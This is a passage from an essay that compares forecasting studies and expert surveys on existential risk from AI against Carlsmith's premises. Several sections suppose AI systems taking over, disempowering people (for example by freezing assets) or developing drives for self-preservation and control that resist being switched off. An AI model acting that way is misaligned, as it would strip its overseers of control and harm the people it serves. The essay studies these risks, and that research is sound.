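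The study also asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few other famous problems in mathematics. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Todd reports that it happened in September 2026. Neither group expected it, but both had said that it would barely change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%.

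People may misjudge what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their views, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had started to take AI seriously.

### Estimates after an AI disaster

One of the study's questions comes close to Carlsmith's fifth premise. Participants considered a scenario with two AI disasters by 2030. The first kills at least 10,000 people or costs $1 billion within three days. The second, within three years of the first, kills at least 100,000 people or costs $10 billion. The median sceptic gave this scenario a 0.25% chance and would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3% if it happened.

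Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a similar answer to a different question. Given a trillion-dollar failure, their final medians for disempowerment and catastrophe multiply to 2% (5% × 40%), compared with 38% for Carlsmith's. This is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters' confidence in human recovery wasn't just a product of Carlsmith's wording. The evidence would be stronger if the two questions covered more similar events. The disasters in the Institute's question could cost a hundredth as much and could be caused by terrorists using AI, and the question isn't conditional on alignment being hard.

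The sceptics said their estimate would rise thirteenfold after two such disasters, so their optimism rested partly on recovery and partly on expecting AI to do no serious harm in the near future. In Carlsmith's argument, that expectation is mostly a doubt about the premise that there will be high-impact failures.

The concerned group's answers are harder to interpret. Their median for a world with two such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes to think. When the researchers asked again and allowed about an hour, it was 17%, below their starting 25%. One person said 90% and another 6%. A disaster could show that AI is dangerous, or it could frighten people into controlling it, and these participants evidently didn't agree on which effect would be larger. Rosenberg and colleagues take the change as a sign that conditional forecasts like these may not be reliable. That is also a reason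 for caution about every premise after the first in Carlsmith's argument.

### Looking for more informative questions

The Institute also tested a way to produce better cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Each named plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, including events that would matter only if an earlier one had happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their minds.

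The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. For questions due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The better performance of the interview questions is unsurprising, because they were designed to be informative about extinction, while people on forecasting platforms pick questions for many reasons.

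The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It was about 6% as informative as an oracle, while the best question from the platforms scored 0.3%. In Carlsmith's terms, it covers a high-impact failure and the start of the path to disempowerment. The second-highest question, at 3.6%, was about small-scale disempowerment. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

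These scores come from only eight people, all fairly sceptical. The experts, who were much more worried, also found concrete harms informative but cared more than the superforecasters about whether alignment had succeeded. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether this difference reflects expertise or a higher starting estimate, because their sample had no sceptical experts or worried superforecasters. But the same pattern appeared in the adversarial collaboration, which makes it a little more credible.

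### What AI experts believe and argue about

Most of the people in these studies had spent a long time thinking about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and three of these correspond roughly to Carlsmith's premises.

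| Statement | Nearest premise | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | Timelines | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Alignment difficulty | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | Disempowerment | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |

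Safety researchers and academics nearly agreed about self-preservation but disagreed widely about whether people could turn the systems off. Similarly, in Carlsmith's data, people who accept that AI may be misaligned still disagree about whether humans would keep control. The two groups also disagreed about timelines, more than the forecasters did. The safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme, so the exact averages don't mean much.

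Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. The rest saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. Someone's answer on one premise therefore predicts their answers on others, as in Bates's survey, which makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to any single premise.

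Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, and those who knew less about it were more likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead people to read the research, as Bates noted about experts. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments well after 80 hours and were still sceptical, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

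*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises and looked for the points where optimists' and pessimists' reasoning first became incompatible. On existential risk, 40% of these points were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts, and 11% were values.

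For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from its failures. The question about recovery is close to premise 5. The small share of the disagreement attributed to values also fits the modest effect of the catastrophe premise, the only one of the six that depends heavily on ethics.

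The podcast gives less support to the idea that the late premises matter most. The optimists most often argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a doubt about timelines. Another of their arguments was that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, which is a doubt about alignment. However, Koçak and colleagues counted arguments without measuring how much each one affected anyone's estimate, and many of the interviews took place before recent progress made long timelines harder to defend.

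### Estimates that use other steps

Some published estimates divide the future too differently from Carlsmith's to compare premise by premise. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), for example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He split this into separate outcomes whose probabilities add up to the total.

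| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Takeover is the largest item in Christiano's total, but more than half of the total comes from disasters that Carlsmith's argument leaves out. Because the total is a sum, the natural test is to set one item to zero, and the 100% test doesn't work. Ruling out takeover would lower Christiano's total to 24%, while ruling out any single premise would lower Carlsmith's estimate to zero.

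The fairest comparison is between Christiano's 22% and Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment. Christiano assumes that powerful AI exists, so we have to remove Carlsmith's timelines premise. Dividing Carlsmith's 5.4% by the 65% he gave that premise yields 8.3%, a little over a third of Christiano's number. Christiano doesn't say how much of the 22% depends on alignment being hard and how much on people failing to respond, so the remaining gap can't be traced to particular premises. He gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover, so he thought about half of takeovers would end that way.

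*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6%. If each chance is 90%, the risk is 66%.

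In this scheme, the story most likely to save humanity carries the most weight. Suppose someone gives the four stories chances of 20%, 10%, 50% and 30%, in the order above. The risk is then:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 25%

If this person saw no chance of systems having safe goals, their estimate of the risk would double from 25% to 50%. Seeing no chance of detection would raise it to only 36%.

The first and third stories correspond roughly to Carlsmith's premises on timelines and alignment difficulty. The fourth covers most of what he splits into premises on high-impact failures and disempowerment, so an estimate for it doesn't show whether someone expects people to prevent the first disaster or to recover from it. The stories also have no deadline, so a safeguard that works until 2070 and then fails would make Carlsmith's conclusion false but wouldn't count as a survival story.
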